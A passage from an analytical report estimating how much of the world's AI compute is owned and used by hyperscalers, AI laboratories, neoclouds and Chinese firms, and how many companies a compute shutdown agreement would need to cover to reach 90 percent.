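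At last year's Blackwell prices, $51.3 billion would buy at most 3 to 4 million H100e, about as much as Microsoft owned at the end of 2025 (own calculation). Spending on other equipment will lower that figure, but newer chips usually offer more compute per dollar, which would raise it. SpaceX expects the leases to start in the first half of 2027, so none of these chips are in the current stock.

Nvidia wants to make this kind of finance available to many more of its customers. On 10 August 2026, it announced agreements with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. A financing vehicle would borrow from investors, buy the chips and lease them to an AI company, whose payments would go toward the debt. Roytburg (2026), in *Nvidia found a new way to keep the AI boom funded*, expects much of the money to come from insurers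 and retirement savings. Nvidia may support up to 25 percent of some projects to protect lenders if the chips lose value faster than expected.

The $500 billion is more than four and a half times Nvidia's data center revenue in its latest quarter (own calculation). Only part of it will buy extra chips. Some will pay for data centers, and *Nvidia taps Wall Street for $500 billion funding commitment* (Brush, King and Gillespie, 2026) reports that deals already under way would count towards the total. The firms gave few details about timing.

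If the plan succeeds, special purpose vehicles could own a substantial share of new Nvidia chips. Brush and colleagues also report that Nvidia was in talks to finance $350 billion of chip purchases by OpenAI for a planned data center in Ohio. OpenAI might then own or lease chips itself, as Anthropic has begun to do. Companies that used to keep their compute for themselves are also starting to rent it out. Fortune reported that Meta was in talks in July to lease computing power to Anthropic for up to $10 billion over two years.

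### How much the laboratories use

The list of companies that use AI compute differs from the list of those that own it. Epoch AI estimates how much compute five American laboratories used for research, training and running their models in December 2025. The table shows their use as a share of the roughly 16 million H100e in operation and of the 20 million sold. The first is the fairer comparison, because only chips that are running can be in use. Both sets of shares are this report's own calculations.

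| Laboratory | Median estimate (H100e) | 90 percent confidence interval | Share of compute sold | Share of compute running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 9% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 8% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 6% | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 5% | 6% |
| SpaceX | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 3% | 4% |
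| All five | 6,127,000 | | 31% | 38% |

The five laboratories' share of running compute depends on how long chips take to install. If installation took six months instead of three, only about 12 million H100e were running, and the laboratories used 51 percent of that compute (own calculation). Epoch AI thinks the true share was probably under half.

OpenAI's figure is the best supported, because the company disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this into a chip count by assuming that OpenAI's cloud suppliers had bought the same mix of Nvidia GPUs as other customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also gives a separate estimate of 1.64 million H100 equivalents, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion, which agrees well with the estimate based on capacity.

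The evidence for Anthropic is weaker because it rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI, its main competitor, wrote for investors. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year. Both numbers could be right if Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year or rented cheaper chips. Amazon's Indiana campus alone provided Anthropic with about 470,000 H100e, so a total above 1 million is credible.

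The compute available to Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory is hard to estimate because each shares its parent company's chips with other parts of the business. Google expected about half of its computing capacity to go to its cloud business in 2025, with the rest shared between DeepMind and products such as search. By outside estimates, Meta's laboratory uses about half of the company's AI compute, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements use the other half. SpaceX used slightly more compute than it owned, probably because it also rented some.

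A laboratory may not control all the compute that runs its models. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centers, and the machines it uses for this could amount to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. Epoch AI leaves these machines out of OpenAI's total, but it counts those that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to run Anthropic's models for their customers, roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for them. In either case, the laboratory may be unable to move the machines to other work or turn them off.

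### The forecast for 2028

Use of AI compute may become much more concentrated. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an August 2026 interview, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel told the podcaster Dwarkesh that he expects the two companies to control most of the world's usable computing power towards the end of 2028 if current trends continue. His main reason is that they earn more from each chip than anyone else and can therefore outbid other buyers. He says a megawatt of compute costs about $10 million to $15 million a year, and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one.

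The forecast can be checked against Patel's own numbers. He estimates that the world will add about 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic started 2026 with just under 4 gigawatts between them, and he expects them to take around 30 percent of the new capacity in 2026 and 45 percent in 2027. Converting Epoch AI's H100e total at OpenAI's ratio of compute to power suggests that the world started 2026 with about 20 gigawatts. If so, the two companies would have about 35 of the world's 100 gigawatts at the end of 2027 (own calculation).

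The outcome then depends on how much of 2028's new capacity the two laboratories take. If they took half, they would end the year with about 70 of 170 gigawatts, or 41 percent. If they took three quarters, they would have 88, or 52 percent (own calculation). Newer chips do more work per watt, so the laboratories' share of compute would be somewhat higher than their share of power in both cases. But if they start with less than half of the compute and take no more than half of what is added, they cannot end up with most of the total, however fast the new chips are. For Patel's forecast to hold, they would therefore have to take well over half of the new compute in 2028.

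Patel acknowledges that this would be difficult. To reach 100 gigawatts together, the laboratories would need 70 to 80 percent of the new capacity, and he thinks they would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to get it. He is also unsure whether Google, Meta and Amazon would sell that much. Safety rules could also slow the laboratories, because a company that can't release its best models earns less from its chips and has less money to bid for capacity.

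Current data supports the direction of the forecast more strongly than its date. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's stock tripled, and that the two laboratories had 15 to 20 percent of running compute at the end of that year. If both growth rates continued, they would have 36 to 47 percent at the end of 2028 (own calculation). Anthropic has signed enough contracts to keep growing. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company also plans to set up its own data centers.

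But 22V Research (2026) added up Anthropic's known deals and expects the company's capacity to grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to just over 30 by the end of the decade. That is far below the 50 gigawatts Anthropic would need in 2028 for its half of Patel's 100. A combined share approaching half by the end of 2028 looks plausible, but a clear majority looks less likely than not.

Patel's forecast is about who uses the compute. He expects SpaceX to build a great deal of it and rent much of that to OpenAI and Anthropic. If he is right, the two laboratories could use most of the world's AI compute while a larger number of companies still controlled the machines.

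### Which companies a shutdown agreement should count

For a shutdown agreement, it is usually best to count the company Epoch AI calls the owner, because that company controls the machines day to day. An ordinary cloud contract usually leaves that control with the owner, but a long lease on dedicated chips can give it to the tenant, as it does with SpaceX and probably with Anthropic's TPUs.

Counting legal owners instead would make the list longer, because one company's chips can be spread across several vehicles. SpaceX's chips would already be divided among SpaceX, Valor's vehicle and, from next year, Apollo's. Grouping vehicles by the firm that arranged them could shorten the list again, since Apollo helped finance chips for both SpaceX and Anthropic, but it would be misleading. Apollo has no evident power to turn off either company's machines while that company pays its rent.

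Counting users instead of owners would make the list much longer today. The five laboratories used 31 percent of the compute sold by the end of 2025, while the five largest owners held 71 percent. Even counting all of Meta's own chips and the half of Google's that it kept for internal use, OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX, Google and Meta would reach only about 41 percent (own calculation). The rest served cloud customers, Chinese companies, research institutions and other businesses, most of which the estimates don't name. If Patel's forecast came true, the list would start with two very large users, but reaching 90 percent could still take many small ones.

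Lenders could still undermine an agreement that they hadn't signed. During a shutdown, companies would still owe rent on chips that earned no revenue. With every batch delivered, SpaceX would owe about $24 billion over the first two years of its new Apollo lease (own calculation), as long as the longest pause Buterin proposed. If a company defaulted, its lenders could sell the chips or lease them to a company outside the agreement. According to Roytburg, Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya thinks GPUs appeal to lenders partly because they can be moved from one operator to another. An agreement among the companies that run the machines would therefore need to suspend their payments or stop lenders from putting repossessed chips back into use.

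## The cumulative curve and where it crosses 90 percent

At the end of 2025, about 40 companies, and no fewer than 18, together held 90 percent of the world's AI compute. Seven large owners held 78 percent. The other 12 percentage points came from companies that mostly held well under 1 percent each, and nobody has published a full list of them. The shares, sums and counts below are this report's own calculations unless credited to a source.

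### The ownership table

The table ranks the owners by their holdings, out of a total stock of 20 million H100e. The figures for the first seven come from chip sales, CoreWeave's filings and SpaceX's data centers. The figures for the three Chinese companies are the midpoints of very wide ranges. Tesla disclosed its figure for September 2025.

| Rank | Owner | AI compute (million H100e) | Share | Cumulative share |
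|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 5.00 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | Microsoft | 3.40 | 17.0% | 42.0% |
| 3 | Amazon | 2.50 | 12.5% | 54.5% |
| 4 | Meta | 2.25 | 11.3% | 65.8% |
| 5 | Oracle | 1.05 | 5.3% | 71.0% |
| 6 | CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3% | 75.3% |
| 7 | SpaceX | 0.55 | 2.8% | 78.0% |
| 8 | Alibaba | 0.186 | 0.9% | 78.9% |
| 9 | ByteDance | 0.172 | 0.9% | 79.8% |
| 10 | Tencent | 0.152 | 0.8% | 80.6% |
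| 11 | Tesla | 0.120 | 0.6% | 81.2% |

The curve rises steeply, then flattens after the fourth company and again after the seventh. The four largest owners supply 66 percentage points. The next three, Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX, add 12 points and together have half as much compute as Google alone. Holdings then drop to about a third of SpaceX's, and the next four companies together add only 3 points.

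Ranks 8 to 11 are provisional because other owners could belong there. There are no reliable figures for the chips that Huawei keeps, for China's state telecom operators or for most private cloud companies. Nvidia doesn't belong on the list. The stock of AI compute excludes the $21 billion of inventory Nvidia held at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI knows of no large clusters that Nvidia owns and runs. Nvidia's researchers do at least some of their work on chips rented from neoclouds.

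The holdings are rounded, but this has little effect on the 90 percent count. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft has just under 3.5 million H100e, and elsewhere it puts Meta at 2.3 million. Using 3.45 million for Microsoft and 2.3 million for Meta would raise the five hyperscalers' share from 71 to 71.5 percent.

A larger discrepancy comes from Epoch AI's newsletter, which puts the same five companies' share of the world's compute at "about two-thirds." An accounting error probably explains the difference. On 15 April 2026, Epoch AI corrected its data because it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which made both "Other" and the world total about 1 million H100e too high. The hyperscalers' 14.2 million H100e is 68 percent of the uncorrected total of 21 million.

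The correction matters for the 90 percent count because it removed almost a quarter of the compute that had no named owner. The seven largest owners would have held only 74 percent of the old total.

The table also mixes two measures. SpaceX's figure covers mainly chips that were already running, while the hyperscalers' figures cover chips sold to them. Of the roughly 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025, Google had around 4 million (still 25 percent), CoreWeave had 781,000 (4.9 percent) and SpaceX had 3.4 percent. The seven owners' combined share would rise by about one percentage point if the other four kept their shares.

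### Adding the Chinese companies one at a time

Many separate companies own the 1.13 million H100e of legally acquired Chinese compute, and none of them could switch off the others' chips. Counting them as a single owner would put "China" in fifth place, just ahead of Oracle, and eight owners would appear to reach 84 percent.

Not counting smuggled chips, no Chinese company had more than about 340,000 H100e even on generous assumptions, so none passes SpaceX. At the midpoints, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent add about 2.6 points and bring the total for the ten largest named owners to just under 81 percent. The remaining 3 points or so of legal Chinese compute belong to Huawei, the telecom operators, Baidu, DeepSeek and an unknown number of others.

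Treating China as one owner would make the count much too low. If no company outside the table held more than 0.5 percent, the 90 percent count would be at least 21 with China as a single owner and at least 29 with the Chinese companies listed separately.

Counting all the legal Chinese compute brings the total to 84 percent, 6 points short of 90. Smuggled chips would add about 3 points, for a total of 87 percent. At least 3 more points have to come from companies outside China that rank below SpaceX, regardless of who holds the Chinese chips.

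Data on where chips end up supports the estimate that Chinese companies own 9 percent of the world's AI compute, counting both legal and smuggled chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has landed in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The two Chinese figures should be close because most chips that Chinese companies own are probably in China. The other 18 percent went to the rest of the world, and some of that belongs to US hyperscalers, which often build data centers abroad.

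### The tail formula

The number of further owners needed depends on how large they are. Let S be the share already counted, and let m be the largest share that any further owner holds. Then n further owners can supply at most n × m, so the number needed to reach 90 percent is at least:

n ≥ (0.90 − S) / m

The result is rounded up to a whole company. After the seven largest owners, S is 0.78. If nobody else holds more than 1 percent, the formula gives (0.90 − 0.78) / 0.01 = 12 more owners, or 19 in total.

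The table below shows the calculation for three values of m, starting once from the seven largest owners and once from all eleven companies in the ownership table. The eleven companies together hold 81.15 percent before rounding.

| Largest further owner (m) | In H100e | Minimum count from seven owners | Minimum count from eleven owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200,000 | 7 + 12 = 19 | 11 + 9 = 20 |
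| 0.5% | 100,000 | 7 + 24 = 31 | 11 + 18 = 29 |
| 0.2% | 40,000 | 7 + 60 = 67 | 11 + 45 = 56 |

At a limit of 1 percent, it is better to start from seven owners, because an unnamed company with 1 percent would rank above Alibaba and so come first in a shortest list. At limits of 0.5 and 0.2 percent, it is better to start from eleven, because the midpoint estimates put Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent above those limits, and Tesla's own figure puts Tesla above them too.

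All these counts are minimums. They assume that every further owner holds exactly m, but in practice most would hold less.

Known owners outside the top eleven help show which value of m is realistic. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists Nvidia clusters as of 1 July 2026, based mostly on public announcements and company documents. The next table converts some of them to H100e, counting each Blackwell as 2.5 and each Hopper as 1. The shares are still percentages of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025.

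| Owner or system | GPUs | H100e | Share of end-2025 stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, a French AI company | 13,800 Blackwells | 35,000 | 0.17% |
| Deutsche Telekom, in Munich | 10,000 Blackwells | 25,000 | 0.13% |
| Voltage Park, a US neocloud | 24,000 Hoppers | 24,000 | 0.12% |
| JUPITER, a German supercomputer | 23,536 Hoppers | 24,000 | 0.12% |
| SoftBank, in Japan | 4,000 Blackwells | 10,000 | 0.05% |
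| E2E Networks, in India | 1,024 Blackwells | 2,600 | 0.01% |

All six systems are well known, but each is below 0.2 percent. Mistral's cluster went live only in mid-2026, when the world's stock was already much larger. Total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, the stock would have been about 36 million H100e in July 2026, and every share in the table would be only slightly more than half as large.

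*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) implies an even larger stock. It puts the capacity of more than 60 large sites at 12 million H100e, or 27 percent of the world's deployed compute, which would make the total 44 million. But some of those sites were still under construction, and if the 12 million includes their planned capacity, the implied total is too high.

The Air Street list is a good guide to typical sizes but not to the largest owners in the remainder. It includes about 461,000 Hoppers, roughly a tenth of the 4.3 million that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia had sold outside China by October 2025. An owner may also have several clusters but only one that is public. For example, the list has about 66,000 H100 equivalents for Tesla's Cortex cluster, while Tesla reported 120,000 in total. A limit of 0.2 percent is probably too low for the largest unnamed owners and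 too high for most of the others.

### The next fifteen neoclouds

Most of the 12 percentage points after SpaceX have to come from Epoch AI's "Other" category. Subtracting the seven largest owners and the legal Chinese total leaves 3.3 million H100e, or 16 percent of the stock. Epoch AI also says that roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute belongs to owners it doesn't list. Nvidia's chips make up about 14 million of the 20 million H100e, so a quarter would be 3.5 million. Both figures come from the same data, so their agreement only checks the arithmetic.

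Neoclouds are probably the largest group in this remainder. CoreWeave claims, based on an outside estimate, to be larger than the next 15 US and European neoclouds combined. If "larger" refers to AI compute, those 15 companies would add at most 4.3 percentage points to the curve.

The claim is recent enough to use with the end-2025 table, since Epoch AI described it as recent in April 2026. The bigger problem is that Epoch AI doesn't report whether the estimate compared chips, power capacity, revenue or signed contracts. Power capacity would be nearly as good a measure as chips, though neoclouds with newer chips than CoreWeave's would have more compute per megawatt. Signed contracts would show little about what the companies owned at the time.

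Revenue data doesn't settle the claim. Synergy Research Group's *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year* forecasts full-year neocloud revenue of more than $23 billion, apparently for 2025. CoreWeave earned $5.1 billion that year. If the next 15 US and European companies together earned less than that, other companies must have earned at least $12.8 billion. This is possible because Synergy counts OpenAI as a neocloud and ranks it as the largest. OpenAI owned almost none of the chips it used, so its revenue doesn't show how many chips neoclouds own.

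Other evidence suggests that the 15 companies own only part of the neoclouds' compute. Epoch AI thinks neoclouds may own most of the Nvidia compute in the remainder. Half of those 3.3 million H100e would be about 8 percent of the world's stock, nearly twice what the 15 could own if CoreWeave's claim is right. The other 4 percentage points would belong to neoclouds in Asia and elsewhere, or to smaller US and European companies. The sixteenth-largest US or European neocloud would own less than 0.3 percent of the world's stock, since it couldn't own more than the average of the 15 above it.

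It is also unclear how many owners share the compute in state-backed "sovereign AI" projects, whose customers are mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. These projects accounted for 15 percent of Nvidia's 2025 sales. If they received the same share of the compute Nvidia sold that year, they got about 1.5 million H100e, or 7 percent of the world's stock. Many of the companies that own these projects are neoclouds, so adding the 7 percent to the neocloud total would count many chips twice. Nvidia lists the countries but gives no figure for each project.

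The remainder may contain many cloud companies beyond CoreWeave's 15, in which case the curve flattens quickly after SpaceX. Otherwise, the claim is based on something other than compute, and a company such as Nebius or Lambda could be larger than the claim implies, so fewer companies would be needed to reach 90 percent. The first explanation looks more likely because, according to Epoch AI, Nebius and Lambda each earn only a small fraction of CoreWeave's revenue.

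### A central count of about 40

Adding up the known groups gives an estimate of the count. The eleven companies in the ownership table hold 81.15 percent. If the 15 neoclouds held the full 4.3 points that CoreWeave's claim allows, 26 companies would hold 85.4 percent. The other 4.6 points needed to reach 90 percent would have to come from other cloud companies, other Chinese owners, businesses and research institutions. If each of these held no more than 0.5 percent, at least ten would be needed, bringing the count to at least 36. If each held no more than 0.2 percent, at least 23 would be needed, bringing the count to at least 49.

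A smoother estimate assumes that holdings shrink steadily with rank. In the ownership table, multiplying each company's rank by its percentage share gives 7.4 for Alibaba, 7.7 for ByteDance, 7.6 for Tencent and 6.6 for Tesla. A simple rule that roughly fits these four is:

share of the owner at rank r = 7 / r percent

Under this rule, the twelfth-largest owner has 0.58 percent, the twentieth has 0.35 percent and the fortieth has 0.175 percent. This pattern is known as Zipf's law, and the sizes of cities roughly follow it. To reach 90 percent, the owners from rank 12 onward have to supply 8.85 points:

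7 × (1/12 + 1/13 + … + 1/40) = 8.81

7 × (1/12 + 1/13 + … + 1/41) = 8.98

The total passes 90 percent at the forty-first owner, which would have about 34,000 H100e, almost exactly the size of Mistral's cluster.

The fit to the four companies is weak evidence for the rule, because three of their holdings are midpoints of wide ranges. The rule is useful mainly because it allows the largest unnamed owners to be several times bigger than the typical ones, which a single limit can't do. Its result falls between 36 and 49, so about 40 is a reasonable central count.

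That is roughly five times the seven or eight companies that Epoch AI's sample of mostly large data centers would suggest.

A lower bound on the number of companies requires generous but possible assumptions. If Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent owned as much as their high estimates, 915,000 H100e in total, the ten largest owners would have 82.6 percent. If each further owner had 1 percent, eight more would bring the total past 90 percent, making 18 companies in all.

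This would require eight companies not named in the ownership estimates, each with 200,000 H100e. If CoreWeave's claim holds for compute, no more than four of them could be US or European neoclouds, because the 15 companies together have at most 4.3 percent. The others would have to be Asian cloud companies, less well-known Chinese owners or private businesses. A few owners of that size may well exist, but eight are unlikely.

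The count could be much lower than 18 only if the unknown owners were even larger. If the eighth to twelfth owners were all as big as SpaceX, the count would be 12. But no Chinese company reaches SpaceX's size even on the high estimates, and the 15 neoclouds together had at most about one and a half times as much compute as SpaceX, so almost all of those five owners would have to come from outside both groups.

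### Counts for 50, 75, 80, 90 and 99 percent

The next table compares the company counts for different shares of the stock. The central counts use the ownership table up to 80 percent and the 7/r rule beyond it. The lower bounds use the high Chinese estimates and the limit of 1 percent for everybody else.

| Share of the world's AI compute | Central count | Lower bound | Size of the last owner in the central count |
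|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 3 | Amazon, 2.5 million H100e |
| 75% | 6 | 6 | CoreWeave, 850,000 |
| 80% | 10 | 9 | Tencent, 152,000 |
| 90% | about 40 | 18 | about 34,000 |
| 99% | about 150 or more | 27 | under 10,000 |

Google, Microsoft and Amazon together own 54.5 percent of the world's compute, which is 900,000 H100e more than half, so the count of three for 50 percent is solid. The count of six for 75 percent is less secure, because the six largest owners pass that mark by only a quarter of a point, or 50,000 H100e. If the world total were slightly larger, SpaceX would be needed as a seventh. The count for 80 percent depends on estimates of holdings in China that are little better than guesses, but nine or ten companies is a fair estimate.

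About ten companies, most of them well known, control 80 percent of the world's AI compute. Reaching 90 percent takes about 30 more, each with a third of a percentage point on average. Many of the additional companies are private, some have never disclosed how many chips they own, and they are spread over several continents.

Going from 90 to 99 percent, the two ends of Buterin's range, adds more than a hundred owners under the 7/r rule. The true increase is probably larger, because about 170 owners would hold the entire stock under that rule. The real list must be longer, since it includes universities, research laboratories and ordinary businesses with a few hundred or a few thousand chips each.

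Reported orders of 200 or 300 chips on China's black market suggest how long the tail of small owners could be. If every buyer had 300 H100s, it would take about 670 of them to own 1 percent of the world's AI compute. The lower bound of 27 owners for a 99 percent share would require 17 unnamed owners with 200,000 H100e each and almost no small owners, so a count in the hundreds is much more plausible.

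## How far uncertainty moves the count

On 15 April 2026, Epoch AI removed about a million double-counted H100 equivalents from its "Other" category. The correction didn't change any large owner's holdings, but it lowered the 90 percent count by nine companies.

Most of the shares and all of the counts below are this report's own calculations. They start from the central estimate, in which the seven largest owners hold 78 percent of 20 million H100e and the count is 41, or about 40. Each test changes one assumption and, unless noted otherwise, scales the holdings of all the smaller owners up or down together so the shares still add up to 100 percent.

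### Before and after the April correction

| | Before (21 million H100e) | After (20 million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the five hyperscalers | 67.6% | 71.0% |
| Share of the seven largest owners | 74.3% | 78.0% |
| Companies needed for 50 percent | 3 | 3 |
| Companies needed for 75 percent | 8 | 6 |
| Companies needed for 90 percent | 50 | 41 |

The count of 50 is based on the assumption that the extra million made every small owner look bigger. If it had instead made the list of small owners look longer, while each owner stayed the same size, the count before the correction would have been 77.

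The correction also explains the older figure of about two thirds for the five hyperscalers. Epoch AI's newsletter gave that figure along with about 60 percent for the start of 2024, whereas the corrected figures are 71 and 63 percent. Undoing the correction by multiplying these by 20/21 gives 67.6 and 60.0 percent, so a single error of 5 percent explains both differences. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) also reflects the old data. It gives a total of 21.3 million H100e for the end of 2025, and the hyperscalers' 14.2 million is exactly two thirds of that.

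Some people don't count Oracle as a hyperscaler, and the other four also hold about two thirds (65.8 percent) of the corrected total. A report that gives "two thirds" without naming the companies could therefore be either out of date or correct for the shorter list.

### Why an error in "Other" matters more

The seven largest owners hold 15.6 million H100e, and 90 percent of the world's stock is 18 million, so smaller owners have to supply the missing 2.4 million. If T is the world total and L is what the seven hold:

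missing compute = 0.9 × T − L

If an estimate of Google's holdings is 1 million H100e too low, correcting it raises both T and L by 1 million, so the missing compute falls by 100,000. If the estimate for "Other" is too low by the same amount, correcting it raises only T, and the missing compute grows by 900,000. An error in "Other" therefore has nine times the effect of an equal error in a large owner's holdings.

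Epoch AI's estimate for Google's TPUs, for example, is large and uncertain, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e.

| Google's TPUs (H100e) | World total | Google's share | Share of the seven | 90 percent count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 million | 19.3 million | 22.3% | 77.2% | 43 |
| 3.8 million (central) | 20.0 million | 25.0% | 78.0% | 41 |
| 4.5 million | 20.7 million | 27.5% | 78.7% | 39 |

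The range of 1.4 million H100e is more than Oracle owned, yet it moves the count by only four companies.

### Errors that companies share

Epoch AI gets its intervals from Monte Carlo models. These draw a value for each uncertain input, such as the price of a Blackwell GPU or Microsoft's share of Nvidia's sales, and calculate each owner's holdings from those values. They repeat this many times with new draws. The median result is the headline estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the interval.

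The estimates for two companies in such a model tend to rise and fall together, because both depend on how many chips Nvidia sold. If Nvidia sold between 8 and 12 million H100e, and company A bought 20 percent and company B 17 percent, then A would own between 1.6 and 2.4 million and B between 1.36 and 2.04 million. These ranges overlap, but A owns more than B whatever the total is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns against taking an overlap to mean that two companies might switch ranks.

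For the same reason, shares change less than totals. Nvidia's chips make up about 14 million of the 20 million H100e. If Nvidia had sold 10 percent more to every buyer, Microsoft's holdings would rise from 3.4 to 3.74 million, but its share of the world total would rise only from 17.0 to 17.5 percent. The 90 percent count would stay at 41, and it would fall to 40 if Nvidia had sold 10 percent less. These changes are larger than the known discrepancy, since the shipments Nvidia's chief executive disclosed would add about 6 percent to its total.

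An error in the estimated split of Nvidia's sales among buyers would change the count more. Epoch AI's rougher model, based on capital spending, gives Microsoft 300,000 fewer H100e and Meta 200,000 fewer. If smaller owners had bought all of those chips, the count would rise to 47. But Nvidia has disclosed that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle together bought about half of its data center products in 2025, so any chips that Microsoft didn't buy probably went to the other three. If only Meta's 200,000 went to smaller owners, the count would be 43.

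Intervals also can't account for mistakes in the model's design. In January 2026, Epoch AI changed its assumptions about how quickly Google moved to newer TPUs, and its estimate of total TPU compute rose by 36 percent, although the number of chips rose by only about 5 percent. Reversing that change would lower today's estimate to 2.8 million H100e, below the current interval. Two months later, Amazon's own count of its Trainium2 chips reduced the estimate for them by more than 40 percent.

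These revisions were large, but they affected large owners. Undoing the TPU change would raise the 90 percent count to 44, and undoing the Trainium2 change would lower it to 39. Nobody has checked "Other" in a comparable way, and an error of the same size there would change the count far more.

### Measuring inference instead of arithmetic

H100e measures how fast a chip can do arithmetic. During inference, when a chip runs a trained model, it often spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

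The gap between the index and arithmetic speed is very large for Nvidia's newest systems. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the index gives a GB300, a late Blackwell chip, about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for agentic work, in which an AI model carries out long tasks in many steps, but the GB300 is only 2.5 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic. Much of the gain comes from the connections between chips. A GB300 in a group of 72 linked GPUs has about 1.9 times the capacity of a similar GPU in a group of eight.

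Inference capacity also depends on how fast each user needs an answer. In one published test of Nvidia's next generation, a system serving 1,536 requests at once produced about 49,000 tokens (pieces of text) per second, but each user got only 32 per second. With five requests, each user got 161 per second and the total was about 800. The factor of 25 is therefore specific to the workload that Epoch AI modeled.

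Epoch AI hasn't published ownership shares in this unit, but two tests with extreme assumptions give a rough range. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* counts 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s at the end of 2025, about 40 percent of the world's compute when measured in H100e. Both tests treat all 3.4 million chips as GB300s, so each H100e of their compute counts ten times. They also assume the hyperscalers bought these chips in proportion to their shares of Nvidia's 2025 revenue, and use approximate Blackwell holdings for CoreWeave and SpaceX.

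In the first test, every other chip keeps its old weight. Google's share falls from 25 to 12 percent, because most of its compute comes from TPUs, and Microsoft becomes the largest owner with 20 percent. The seven companies' share falls to about 72 percent, and the number of companies needed to reach 90 percent rises to 56.

In the second test, TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips gain as much as Nvidia's do. Google then has 33 percent and the seven have 80 percent, so the count falls to 34.

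Recent tests of the chips suggest that the first assumption rates Google's chips too low. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that the TPUv7 delivered up to 50 percent more inference per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300 in one comparison. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) found that TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 matched or beat the GB300 on the cost of generating text. But a cheap chip can deliver more per dollar while doing less work than an expensive one, and most of the custom chips in the 2025 stock were older models. The second assumption is therefore too generous, and the count is probably between 34 and 56.

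Arithmetic speed is a reasonable measure if the cut is meant to stop large training runs, but inference capacity is more relevant if the cut is meant to limit how many AI agents can run at once. A 90 percent cut in H100e could reduce inference capacity by much less than 90 percent. If the remaining 10 percent were all GB300 systems, it would provide about a fifth of the world's inference capacity under the first assumption.

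The choice of unit will probably matter more over time. Inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). A company that stops buying new chips therefore loses its share of inference capacity faster than its share of H100e.

### Chips in warehouses and chips in the scrapyard

The stock includes chips that have not been installed yet. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. Counting only running chips, the seven largest owners have about 79 percent of the compute, and it takes 38 companies to reach 90 percent.

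The technology writer Ed Zitron thinks the delay is much longer. In *Where're All The AI Chips?* (2026), he argues that most GPUs are uninstalled because companies buy them years before they have anywhere to plug them in. The main evidence concerns Microsoft, which had about 2.2 million GPUs, mostly H100s and H200s, according to an August 2026 investigation by Zitron and the *Guardian*. Bloomberg then reported that only about 2 of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts of data center capacity were built around AI chips.

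If four fifths of those 2.2 million GPUs were Hoppers and the rest Blackwells, they would equal about 2.9 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft had bought nearly 3.5 million by the end of 2025. Together, these figures would imply a delay of more than six months instead of three.

But Zitron couldn't establish whether the 2.2 million included the chips that Microsoft sets aside for OpenAI, and those chips could easily close the gap. The power figure is also doubtful. Zitron calculated 1.993 gigawatts from the mix of GPUs, or about 906 watts per GPU, but CoreWeave's filings imply 1,472 watts for a Hopper and its share of the server. Zitron's calculation probably left out the rest of the server equipment, and its close match with Bloomberg's 2 gigawatts may be a coincidence.

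The data centers that Epoch AI has located also make it hard to believe that most of the world's chips are idle. Epoch's data center hub covers about 46 percent of the world's compute, though the interval around that estimate is very wide, and the hub leaves out most small sites and nearly all of China. SemiAnalysis disputes a related claim, that developers were building only about 5 of the 12 gigawatts of data centers due to open in the United States in 2026. Using satellite images, it found that two hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. This is good evidence that buildings are going up, but it doesn't show how many contain working chips.

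The 90 percent count depends less on how many chips are idle than on who owns them. If every company had half its chips in storage, every share would stay the same. If the five hyperscalers had half of theirs in storage and everyone else had installed all their chips, the count would rise to 68. If the seven largest owners had installed all their chips and everyone else only half, it would fall to 13. Both cases are extreme, but there is hardly any data on how quickly smaller owners install their chips.

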